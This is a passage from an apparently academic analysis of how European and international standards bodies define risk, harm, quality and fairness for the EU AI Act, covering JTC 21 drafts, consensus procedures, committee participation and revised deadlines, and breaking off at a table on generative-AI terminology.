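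Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that the standard's interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means. She cites Facebook's system for showing job advertisements, which a Dutch human rights body ruled discriminatory in February 2025 because of how it treated men and women. France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both bodies judged the system from outside the company, after people had used it. Bias standards are supposed to help providers find such discrimination earlier, when their own staff usually do the checking.

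## Risk and quality management: when a definition must fit European law

The European draft on bias is one of several standards that JTC 21 is writing to support the EU AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These companies must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and run a quality management system. The Act describes most of these duties in broad terms, and standards are supposed to fill in the details.

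SC 42 already had standards on some of these subjects, but they define risk in a way that does not fit the Act.

### How a standard becomes a route to compliance

The EU has regulated products such as toys and machinery through standards since the 1980s. For AI, the procedure has five steps:

1. The European Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Its request of May 2023 covered ten aspects of AI systems, including risk management, human oversight and conformity assessment, according to The European Files.
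2. JTC 21, their joint committee, drafts the text. An annex matches its clauses to articles of the Act.
3. The Commission assesses the draft before it goes out for public comment.
4. National bodies comment and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission reviews the published text and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this last check).

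After the fifth step, the document is a harmonised standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that systems that follow such a standard have a legal "presumption of conformity". An authority must assume that they meet the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they do not.

Companies can also comply through the Commission's own "common specifications", other standards, or technical solutions they develop themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the October 2025 draft of JTC 21's quality management standard. But a provider that develops its own solution has to show that the solution satisfies the law. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of hiring software also check their own products, without an outside body. The wording of a harmonised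 standard therefore strongly influences what their staff look for.

Judges may also have to interpret that wording, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The case concerned the stone under an Irish youth centre.

All this limits how the drafters can define a term. SC 42 can adopt any definition its members agree on, but if JTC 21 adopts one narrower than the law's, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard, which would then lose most of its purpose. The Commission also uses this power before publication. It found that the cybersecurity draft needed improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafters started an extensive rewrite, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

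JTC 21 avoids some of this trouble by copying definitions from the Act. Its drafts define an AI system in the Act's words, except that they replace "may" with "can". They therefore include the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which SC 42 had avoided.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the general ISO standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are usually those of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect can be good or bad. Under this definition, the possibility that a new product will sell twice as well as expected is a risk. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's 2023 standard on AI management systems, shortens the definition to the "effect of uncertainty".

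Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. The Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so its definition of risk doesn't cover unexpected benefits or a company's losses.

The Act's definition of risk also comes from ISO and IEC. iTeh's catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* contains much of the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft European standard on risk. The entry traces the same wording to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing about safety. ISO has long had one definition of risk for managers and another for safety engineers. The EU followed the safety engineers, as BS 8611 had when it treated deception as a hazard.

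JTC 21 still had to change Guide 51's definition of harm, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. The May 2026 draft adds "interference with fundamental rights". It removes property and the environment, except where damage to them can lead to one of the other harms.

The draft defines interference as an impairment of the protection a right provides, and does not require detriment. Secretly watching a woman can interfere with her privacy even if she never finds out. This goes further than BS 8611, which ties ethical harm to well-being. People's perceptions can inform the assessment but do not settle it.

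This fits the law better but makes the engineer's job harder. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions, and notes that the content of both can change over time. An engineer can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but may need a lawyer to find out whether a mistake interferes with a right.

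The draft's scope also changed. An older version, still in the Slovenian text of the same catalogue entry, included effects on organisations and the market. The May 2026 version leaves these out and adds that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ETUC reported in December 2025 that the working group was reviewing the scope to clarify which entities it applied to. This review explains part of the change, but the report does not show whether anyone wanted to keep the organisation's point of view.

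### One hiring system, two assessments

Suppose a company sells software that ranks 10,000 job applicants a year and marks them down for career gaps. As a result, 200 well-qualified women who took time off to have children don't get an interview, and hardly any of them learn why.

The company first uses ISO 31000, with profit and growth as its objectives. It estimates a 10 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit costing €300,000, an expected loss of €30,000 a year. Changing the software would cost €150,000 a year in extra testing and lost speed, so the company buys insurance and leaves the software alone. It also records as a positive risk that fast rankings might attract more customers than planned.

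It then follows the process in prEN 18228. The hazard is that the software treats a career gap as a bad sign. The harm is discrimination against the women, which interferes with a fundamental right. This harm is almost certain to happen to somebody every year and is severe because it affects their livelihood. The draft's notes on vulnerable groups mention people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood and people who have lost a job.

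| | ISO 31000, with commercial objectives | AI Act and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could lose | The company | The applicants |
| What could go wrong | A lawsuit | Discrimination against qualified women |
| How likely it is | 10% a year | Almost certain, for about 200 women a year |
| Effect of insurance | Reduces the risk | None |
| Faster rankings | A positive risk | Not a risk |
| Likely decision | Insure and carry on | Change how the software treats career gaps |

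Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must first try to eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The insurance policy does not reduce the risk to the applicants, because it only pays the company.

The definitions also differ because ISO's uses the word "uncertainty". If tests show that the software will reject these women every year, their rejection is no longer uncertain. Read literally, the ISO definition then covers only what is still uncertain, such as whether they will sue. The Act's definition still covers the harm, with a probability of 100 per cent.

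An organisation that uses ISO 31000 chooses its own objectives, but under the Act, risks to health, safety and fundamental rights count whatever those objectives are. A defender of the ISO approach could still call the example unfair, because a company can make fair treatment one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. A conscientious company could therefore reach the same decision by either route.

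The European draft also leaves the provider much discretion. It requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the "current values of society", a phrase also used in Guide 51. If the company cut the number of women it wrongly rejected from 200 to 20, it could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. The draft suggests consulting affected people, or representatives such as advocacy groups, when setting the criteria. They might well disagree with the company, and the definition of risk would not show who was right.

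### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI, and companies can be certified to it. According to ETUC, the standard does not cover all the quality management duties in Article 17 of the EU AI Act, so JTC 21 wrote prEN 18286.

The October 2025 draft has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, all of which Article 17 requires. It also redefines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which something's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, including customers' expectations. A note in the draft explains that the concept in ISO 9001 differs from its own by including these expectations.

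If the hiring software pleases employers by giving them a good shortlist in seconds, that counts towards its quality under the ISO definition. Under the European draft, employers' satisfaction is irrelevant. The software lacks quality if it breaks the law, and a lawful product would qualify even if no employer wanted it. The drafters also removed the words "degree of", so the definition no longer suggests that a product can have more or less quality.

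The definition is odd as an account of quality, but it suits the standard's purpose, which is to show that a provider meets its legal duties. Customers can set out their own expectations in a contract. People used to ISO 9001 may still misunderstand the standard, because both use the term "quality management system".

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could build the draft's requirements into its existing management system. The draft allows this and includes a table showing how its requirements correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC also put ISO/IEC 42001 out for comment from November 2025 to February 2026, with the aim of adopting it unchanged as a European standard. If they adopt it, a company could follow a European standard on managing AI and still not have the presumption of conformity for Article 17.

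JTC 21 also planned a two-part "AI trustworthiness framework". SC 42 defines trustworthiness in terms of stakeholders' expectations, but the European framework takes its subjects from the Act. In December 2025, Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 accuracy and robustness. iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* shows that by the end of May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging. The draft gives no reason for the change. The risk management draft, which had gone out three weeks earlier, still used Part 1's old title.

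Definitions moved between drafts in the same way. The October 2025 draft on quality management took its definition of harm, which included damage to property and the environment, from the risk management draft. The risk management draft then dropped both as harms in their own right. If a provider had used the two drafts together in May 2026, a robot that ruined a carpet without endangering anyone would have caused harm under the quality management draft but not under the risk management draft. Such mismatches are hard to avoid when several groups write related standards at once. JTC 21 has a forum to find inconsistent terms across its projects.

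### An international text or a European one?

The Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN signed in 1991, gives preference to international standards. If ISO has a suitable text, or is working on one, CEN normally adopts it, sometimes through a simultaneous vote in both organisations. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. CEN can still write its own standard if the international one does not meet European needs, and EU law can create such a need.

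JTC 21 must consider adopting standards from SC 42, but its own standards should "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

The argument for European texts is largely about sovereignty. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states passed the AI Act. If JTC 21 had to take its definition of risk from SC 42, countries such as the United States and China would have a vote on what counts as complying with the Act, while the Commission, which is only a liaison organisation in SC 42, would not. This argument is strongest for words such as "harm", because the rights that could be harmed come from the EU's own charter.

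The argument is weaker as a defence of CEN and CENELEC in particular, because their members include the national standards bodies of the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Switzerland. BSI, the British member, will have to publish standards written for a law that does not apply in Britain as British standards, without changing them.

The opposing case is that most AI companies sell in more than one region. A firm with customers in Paris and Tokyo would rather have one set of procedures than two, and a small firm may be unable to afford both. World Trade Organization rules also support this case, since they require governments to base technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

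JTC 21 has divided the work by subject. SC 42 leads the drafting of ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems log events, and Europe plans to adopt it. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, refers to that standard and adds what the Act requires, such as rules for systems that identify people at a distance. For example, providers must keep logs long enough for someone to discover an irreversible harm and trace its cause. The arrangement seems sensible, because log entries are much the same in any country, but definitions of a rights violation vary a lot.

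### Missed deadlines and the decision to speed up

Writing new European texts took longer than the Commission had allowed. The first deadline was April 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC acknowledged that they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission updated its request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025. The committee missed that deadline too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026.

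The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Disagreement probably mattered as well. In late 2025, the group working on risk management was going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on its draft.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They reduced the number of stages before publication and set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts, according to CMS, a law firm. A draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a second vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

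CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is understandable, because without a second vote, national bodies could not reject a definition that the drafters had changed after the enquiry. But the boards relied on existing rules, and without standards, companies would have had to interpret the Act on their own.

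The measures affected the first standard less than critics might have feared. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, *Artificial Intelligence*, records a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026, so the second vote took place after all. But to save time, the risk management group set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026.

The secrecy of the process also drew criticism. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

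### A new timetable for the Act

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other support. Companies would then not have had to comply before they could find out in detail how to do so. But a slow committee could also have delayed the duties, and companies that disliked the law would have had a reason to keep arguing. The proposal therefore set final dates after which the duties would apply even if the standards were not ready.

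The final law dropped the link and kept only the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have begun. It gives the delay in the standards as one of its reasons. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

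Under the regulation, the Commission must ensure that support is ready in time. If it isn't, the duties still apply, and providers will have to rely on common specifications or their own solutions.

The regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers can use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. JTC 21's definitions of risk and harm may therefore reach robot makers through machinery law.

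By December 2026, only one of the standards, EN 18286, had completed all five steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Standard | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
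|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft; public comment opened in October 2026 |

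The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their makers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

Providers of hiring software may have less than six months to apply the harmonised risk management standard before their duties begin. Germany's public enquiry on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If CEN publishes the standard at the end of March 2027 and the Commission cites it about eleven weeks later, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have it as a harmonised standard by mid-June.

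A company that has lawfully sold a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The seller of the imaginary hiring software could therefore leave its treatment of career gaps unchanged, though women the software rejects could still rely on discrimination law.

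## What consensus rules do to enforceability

The European Commission can refuse to cite a JTC 21 draft that is too weak for the AI Act. BSI, the IEEE and SC 42 faced no such check on most of their documents, so they could publish a definition once sustained opposition to it had stopped, whether or not anyone could later enforce it.

### Seven ways to settle a dispute over a word

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for hiring software, and the first draft contains this rule: "The provider shall keep the gap between men's and women's interview rates below ten percentage points." Some members find ten points too lenient, some find it too strict, and some want no number. The committee could settle the dispute in at least seven ways, each with a parallel in the published standards.

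| Method | The rule afterwards | Where the method appears | What someone can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer verb | The provider *should* keep the gap below ten points | BS 8611, clause 6 | Whether the provider ignored known advice |
| Qualifier | The provider shall keep the gap *appropriate* | Transparency in ISO/IEC 22989 | Whether the provider can justify the gap |
| Split definition | Any gap is *bias*, but whether it is *unfair* depends on context | TR 24027 | The size of the gap |
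| Explanatory note | The rule stays general, and a note lists things that can matter | Trustworthiness in TR 24028 and ISO/IEC 22989 | Whether the provider considered the listed items |
| Scope exclusion | The standard does not cover interview rates | IEEE 7001, on transparency between systems | Nothing under this standard |
| Report in place of a standard | The document describes ways to measure the gap | TR 24027 and TR 24028 | What experts knew at the time |
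| Process in place of outcome | The provider shall measure the gap, set a limit and record both | IEEE 7000, IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC 42001 | The records, and whether the provider kept to its own limit |

These methods do not prove that anyone argued. For BS 8611, only the change in a clause title is public. There is better evidence of disagreement over fairness. For *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed Adam Leon Smith, a BSI representative who had worked on an international standard on algorithmic bias. Smith said the committee often discussed whether and how to address fairness, but avoided defining it because its meaning varied too much between cultures. His description fits TR 24027, though the study does not name the document. The minutes of the IEEE's bias group and Spiekermann's memoir of IEEE 7000 also record disagreements.

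An auditor cannot fail the provider for ignoring a "should" or a technical report, but Miesner and Mattiuzzo warned that a court has more freedom. A rejected applicant's lawyer could show that the provider knew of the recommendation, or that a method for measuring the gap was already public.

When a requirement includes a qualifier such as "appropriate", an auditor can ask the provider why it considers the gap appropriate, and can object if the gap is 60 points and the provider has no reason. In less extreme cases, two competent auditors could disagree. Judges often interpret words such as "reasonable", and a regulator can publish guidance, so "appropriate" may gain a more definite meaning over time. Auditors can use notes to decide what to ask about, but if a note only gives examples, omitting one of them is not a failure.

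When a standard splits the definition, the auditor can establish that the gap is 14 points but needs something outside the standard, such as discrimination law, to call it unfair. She has nothing to test if the standard excludes the topic from its scope. A careful buyer who reads the exclusion will at least know to look for another document, though a less careful one may assume that the certificate covers everything.

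A process standard produces the most records. *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) quotes an expert on how this works in ISO/IEC 42001. The company defines and documents its own performance requirements and shows that it has met them, and the auditor checks the company against those requirements. A hiring software provider that set its limit at a gap of 40 points and stayed at 35 would pass. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". The records can still be useful to a regulator or a court, for example as evidence that a provider knew about a 35-point gap and did nothing to reduce it.

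### Four routes to force

The documents differ in which of four routes to force are open to them: certification, contracts, EU law and the courts.

| Document | Certificate or claim of conformity | Contract | Harmonised standard | Evidence in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | No, the foreword rules it out | Yes, if the contract makes its advice binding | No | Possibly, as good practice |
| IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7003 | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
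| ISO/IEC 22989 | Little to certify, since it defines terms | Yes, as a source of definitions | No | Possibly, for the meaning of a term |
| TR 24027 and TR 24028 | No | Yes, if the contract picks out specific methods | No | Possibly, for what experts knew |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| EN 18286 | Yes | Yes | Yes, since October 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of conformity |

#### Certification

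Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards. They found that few organisations adopt international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an exception, and they cite Anthropic and Infosys among its users. Adoption is low partly because industry groups and government institutes publish competing guidance that works much like a standard, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the choice. They also doubted the value of certifying a product that changes every few months, and some thought certifying the organisation made more sense. No public dataset shows who uses which standard, so these findings depend on the interviewees' impressions.

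#### Contracts

When a standard is vague, the parties to a contract can add the number that the committee left out. An employer could require a gap below ten points, measured by a method from TR 24027. But this only works if the buyer has some power over the seller. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can make all their suppliers get certified. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this is harder with AI, because the same model goes to customers in many sectors and no single group of buyers dominates.

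#### Harmonised standards

Only harmonised standards have to pass an official test of their wording. The European Commission describes its checklist in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts against this list. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

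EN 18286 passed this test although it is about process, because the Act itself requires a quality management system.

The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard does not satisfy the law. Citation also gives the public a right to read the standard. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose harmonised standards on request because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right does not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, so people still cannot read the arguments that produced a standard.

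#### Evidence in court

A standard can help either side in a lawsuit. A provider that followed IEEE 7003 could offer its bias profile as evidence that it took care, while a claimant could cite the standard to show what a careful provider would have done. A vaguer standard helps both sides less. A harmonised standard helps a provider more because it carries a presumption of conformity.

### Who takes part in JTC 21

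CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct generally forbids participants from revealing each other's employers without consent. The three existing counts of them differ.

| Count | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gornet and Herman | Membership list of one working group, with employers looked up online | 218 people, three-quarters of them from private bodies | "Private" includes consumer groups and standards bodies |
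| Corporate Europe Observatory | LinkedIn searches and other online sources | 143 people, 55% of them from corporations or consultancies | Relies on what people say about themselves |
| JTC 21's questionnaire, March 2025 | Answers from members | More than half are from civil society, public authorities or academia, or are independent | The results are on an internal platform |

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, counted 54 people from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. The count may overrepresent consultants, who have an obvious reason to advertise their membership, although the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who lists theirs online. One of Gornet and Herman's interviewees complained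 that people who had never actively contributed were promoting themselves as standards experts.

The questionnaire also has problems, since consultants might call themselves independent. The Commission cited it to the Ombudsman in 2026, but in 2025 it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still held a majority. Companies are probably the largest group, though nobody outside the committee can say by how much.

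None of these counts measures influence. One interviewee estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all the working groups.

#### Inside the meetings

To see how the committee works, Gornet and Herman joined the French standards body and attended meetings of JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects. Between April and October 2024, they also interviewed 16 experts, including academics, consumer representatives, public officials and employees of small and very large companies. The interviews lasted from half an hour to three hours, and the interviewees are anonymous.

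Much of what the experts described was argument about words. One said that "80% of the work consists of knowing what we are talking about". Another said that launching the proposal for the trustworthiness framework took two years and resulted in two paragraphs.

Several interviewees accused large companies of keeping substance out of the standards. They said company experts opposed metrics, arguing that the field was not mature enough, and submitted comments to remove important words. Large companies can also place employees in several national delegations. One expert presented a proposal and saw seven people from seven countries, all working for the same team leader, object within ten seconds.

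An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory an almost identical story, involving seven countries and one line manager. The two studies drew on the same small committee at about the same time, so they may both be reporting the same incident. But other people in both studies described similar behaviour. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts defend comments by colleagues from the same company who sat in other delegations.

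The industry experts whom Gornet and Herman interviewed answered that companies bring knowledge and resources that nobody else has. Some people from civil society shared industry's preference for process standards over fixed limits, because they didn't want a committee to decide how much harm to fundamental rights is acceptable. The strongest supporters of technical detail were mostly academic computer scientists.

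Anonymity lets interviewees speak freely but makes their claims hard to check. At least one claim does not match the published text. An interviewee said that SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, limits transparency to a system's outputs, but the standard refers to "appropriate information about the system".

#### A quarrel over "risk"

Corporate Europe Observatory provides rare evidence that the two definitions of risk caused an open dispute. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the European standard on quality management. The resulting fight delayed the work by more than a year. The expert also said nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 had to fit it to a law. Under ISO's definition, companies could have weighed people's rights against profit.

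This account comes from one anonymous person who favoured the outcome. The Commission confirms that the two definitions do not match and says this is partly why it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, but it does not confirm the lobbying.

#### Civil society's share of the text

Galvagna's study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, names its seven interviewees. One, Philippe Saint-Aubin of the European Trade Union Confederation, commented on a 60-page standard and found his organisation's suggestions in a single footnote. Another, Chiara Giovannini of the consumer group ANEC, recalled six years of work that changed one line.

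These stories may be less damning than they sound. David Filip, who worked for Huawei's research centre in Ireland and led SC 42's group on trustworthiness, said that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a finished standard. It would be better to compare how many of each group's comments the committees accept, but those figures are not public.

Galvagna held the interviews in spring 2022, when JTC 21 had barely started and did not yet have a final request from the Commission. Most of the experts she approached declined, and most of those who agreed were in Britain or Brussels.

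#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the European Commission's supervision of the process. It objected that the public could not see who the members of JTC 21 represented or read the minutes, and that big technology companies prevailed (European Ombudsman). It proposed, among other things, applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and much of the technical expertise with them.

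The European Ombudsman inspected documents from the Commission and the standards bodies, according to her letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026), although she asked for more transparency. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit.

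### Does consensus make standards vague?

Consensus rules could make a standard harder to enforce, because a few persistent objectors can delay a numerical requirement that most members want. One of Gornet and Herman's interviewees described how to block a text by spending three hours on each paragraph until the other experts give up and leave.

Consensus among companies can also produce standards that are precise but weak, not just vague ones. Giovannini told Galvagna about an international standard that set maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, and a European one that set the colour contrast of lift buttons. She thought both were too lenient. Industry representatives kept the existing temperature limits despite evidence from burns hospitals, and the contrast was too low for people with poor sight. Five manufacturers did most of the work on the lift standard, and the Commission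 refused to cite it.

IEEE 7001 is a more direct counterexample. The same organisation produced it under the same rules as IEEE 7000 and 7003, yet an assessor can use its scale to reject a false claim. The group wrote testable levels even though the standard's scope was broad and the science behind its higher levels was immature.

The IEEE 7001 working group reached consensus by leaving open which level of transparency a product must meet. Companies had little reason to oppose a standard that required so little and was not legally binding. Some of the draft's wording was also imprecise, so the standard is only a partial success.

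People involved in the work offer several other explanations for vagueness:

- **Immature science.** Filip told Galvagna that committees must first define a property and then work out how to measure it, and that only after this can a law sensibly require a certain amount of it. This fits robustness and explainability. It doesn't fit fairness so well, because measures of fairness already exist but conflict.
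- **Broad scope.** SC 42's definitions of trustworthiness and transparency have to work for every kind of AI, which probably explains much of their vagueness.
- **Legal caution.** Koene, the former chair of the IEEE's bias group, who also took part in JTC 21, said that experts there "dance around" phrases in the AI Act such as "appropriate level of accuracy". They feel they have no right to define society's norms. Yet the committee that Leon Smith described had no law to implement, and it still avoided defining fairness.
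- **Lack of experts.** Gornet and Herman heard of someone who joined a working group on natural language processing to find out what it was. Shortages like this explain delays and gaps better than they explain vague wording. Recruiting more people doesn't always help, because newcomers reopen questions that the group had nearly settled, as Roberts and Ziosi found.

Companies also have a commercial reason to oppose requirements. "Requirements cost industry a lot of money," the expert from SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory, and blamed lobbying for why ISO and IEC standards on AI often contain only recommendations. Telephone companies have to agree on precise standards because a phone that cannot call other phones is useless, but most AI products work without a shared definition of fairness, so a company loses nothing by blocking one.

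Whether every member needs an agreement probably explains more than the voting rules do. Consensus leads to precise standards when all members need one, but it lets members who would be just as happy without an agreement hold out for weaker wording. They are most likely to succeed where the committee would have to answer a moral question.

Majority voting would not easily solve this problem. A majority could adopt the ten-point limit for hiring software, but the companies that voted against it could ignore the limit because the standard would be voluntary.

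### The case for consensus

One of the main arguments for consensus is that people are more likely to use a standard they have agreed to. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that bodies such as ISO have a good reputation with governments and industry because of their established procedures. Filip thinks that a consensus lasts longer if it includes everyone affected, because fewer people will discover problems later and object. He accepts that including everyone takes more time.

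Wider participation can also improve the text. Koene told Galvagna that people without computer science backgrounds had suggested two of the annexes planned for IEEE 7003, one on cultural differences in bias and one on the laws of different countries. People with social science backgrounds led the work of identifying who a biased system might affect.

Roberts and Ziosi also found that few organisations use the AI standards these procedures have produced, which weakens the argument about adoption. The argument about legitimacy depends on who can take part. One of their interviewees contrasted people whom large companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Delegates from poorer countries often abstain. ISO and IEC count the absence of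 sustained opposition as agreement, and organisations that can't afford to attend have no way to keep up their objections.

### Questions for someone else to answer

Several participants think that committees should not decide some questions. Filip's example is a device that protects workers from injury by watching them. He told Galvagna that a technical committee can work out how to reduce deaths, but not how much privacy workers should give up for it. James Davenport, a mathematician who represented BSI in JTC 21, asked whether hiring software should shortlist equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among the applicants. No British or EU law gave an answer, but he said that "no answer is not good enough for a computer programme".

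If committees should not answer such questions, one alternative is for the European Commission to answer them through common specifications. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should use these for digital products that cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The experts whom Gornet and Herman interviewed were sceptical. They expected the Commission to ask the same people from JTC 21 to write the text, and one warned that the text would then lack the safeguards of the consensus process. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

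Galvagna suggests a public benchmarking institute that would set the thresholds JTC 21 avoids, an idea Koene supported. Roberts and Ziosi would limit the standards bodies to well-established problems and management practices, and leave detailed technical tests to faster organisations.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. It argues that leaving value choices to industry standards creates a "democratic deficit". Governments would instead set the outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy the services of one. The government would audit these regulators to see if they achieved the outcomes. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system could regulate. The plan still leaves the problem of definition. One suggested outcome is a ban on hiring practices with an "unjustifiable disparate impact", and someone would have to decide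 what is unjustifiable.

The experience of IEEE 7001 suggests a simpler division of labour. A parliament or an equality regulator could set the ten-point limit, and a committee could define how to count applicants, how large a sample to use and how to calculate the gap. Each would decide matters within its competence, and an auditor would have a number to check. The obstacle is political, because a legislature that has avoided the question so far may well continue to do so. Davenport thought it unreasonable for policymakers to ask standards bodies for answers they had been unable to give themselves.

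## Whether the definitions fit advanced AI

An auditor checking a number also needs to know which system it applies to. This is fairly easy for hiring software but harder for a general-purpose model, which can draft a letter, write a program or sort job applications. It is harder still for an agent, which uses such a model and software tools to carry out a task in many steps. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that SC 42's other documents rely on, came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

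### The generative AI amendment

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 responded with an amendment on generative AI. In April 2024, the subcommittee gave the project 36 months, with a committee draft due on 26 October 2025 and publication due on 26 October 2026. It also supported making the amendment free to read.

The drafting went faster than planned. National bodies began voting on the enquiry draft on 25 August 2025, two months before even the committee draft was due, and the vote closed on 17 November. The amendment's publication date is less clear. In June 2026, BSI's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), still listed the August 2025 draft as current. An entry for the European edition of the ISO/IEC text gives a forecast publication date of 17 March 2027. ISO and CEN are processing the two editions in parallel, so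 this suggests that the amendment missed its October 2026 target, though the international edition could have come out first.

The enquiry draft from ISO/IEC (2025) adds 17 entries to the vocabulary. Most describe techniques, such as diffusion models and two senses of "transformer". Five of the more general ones show how the drafters approached the subject:

| Term | Draft definition | Difficulty |
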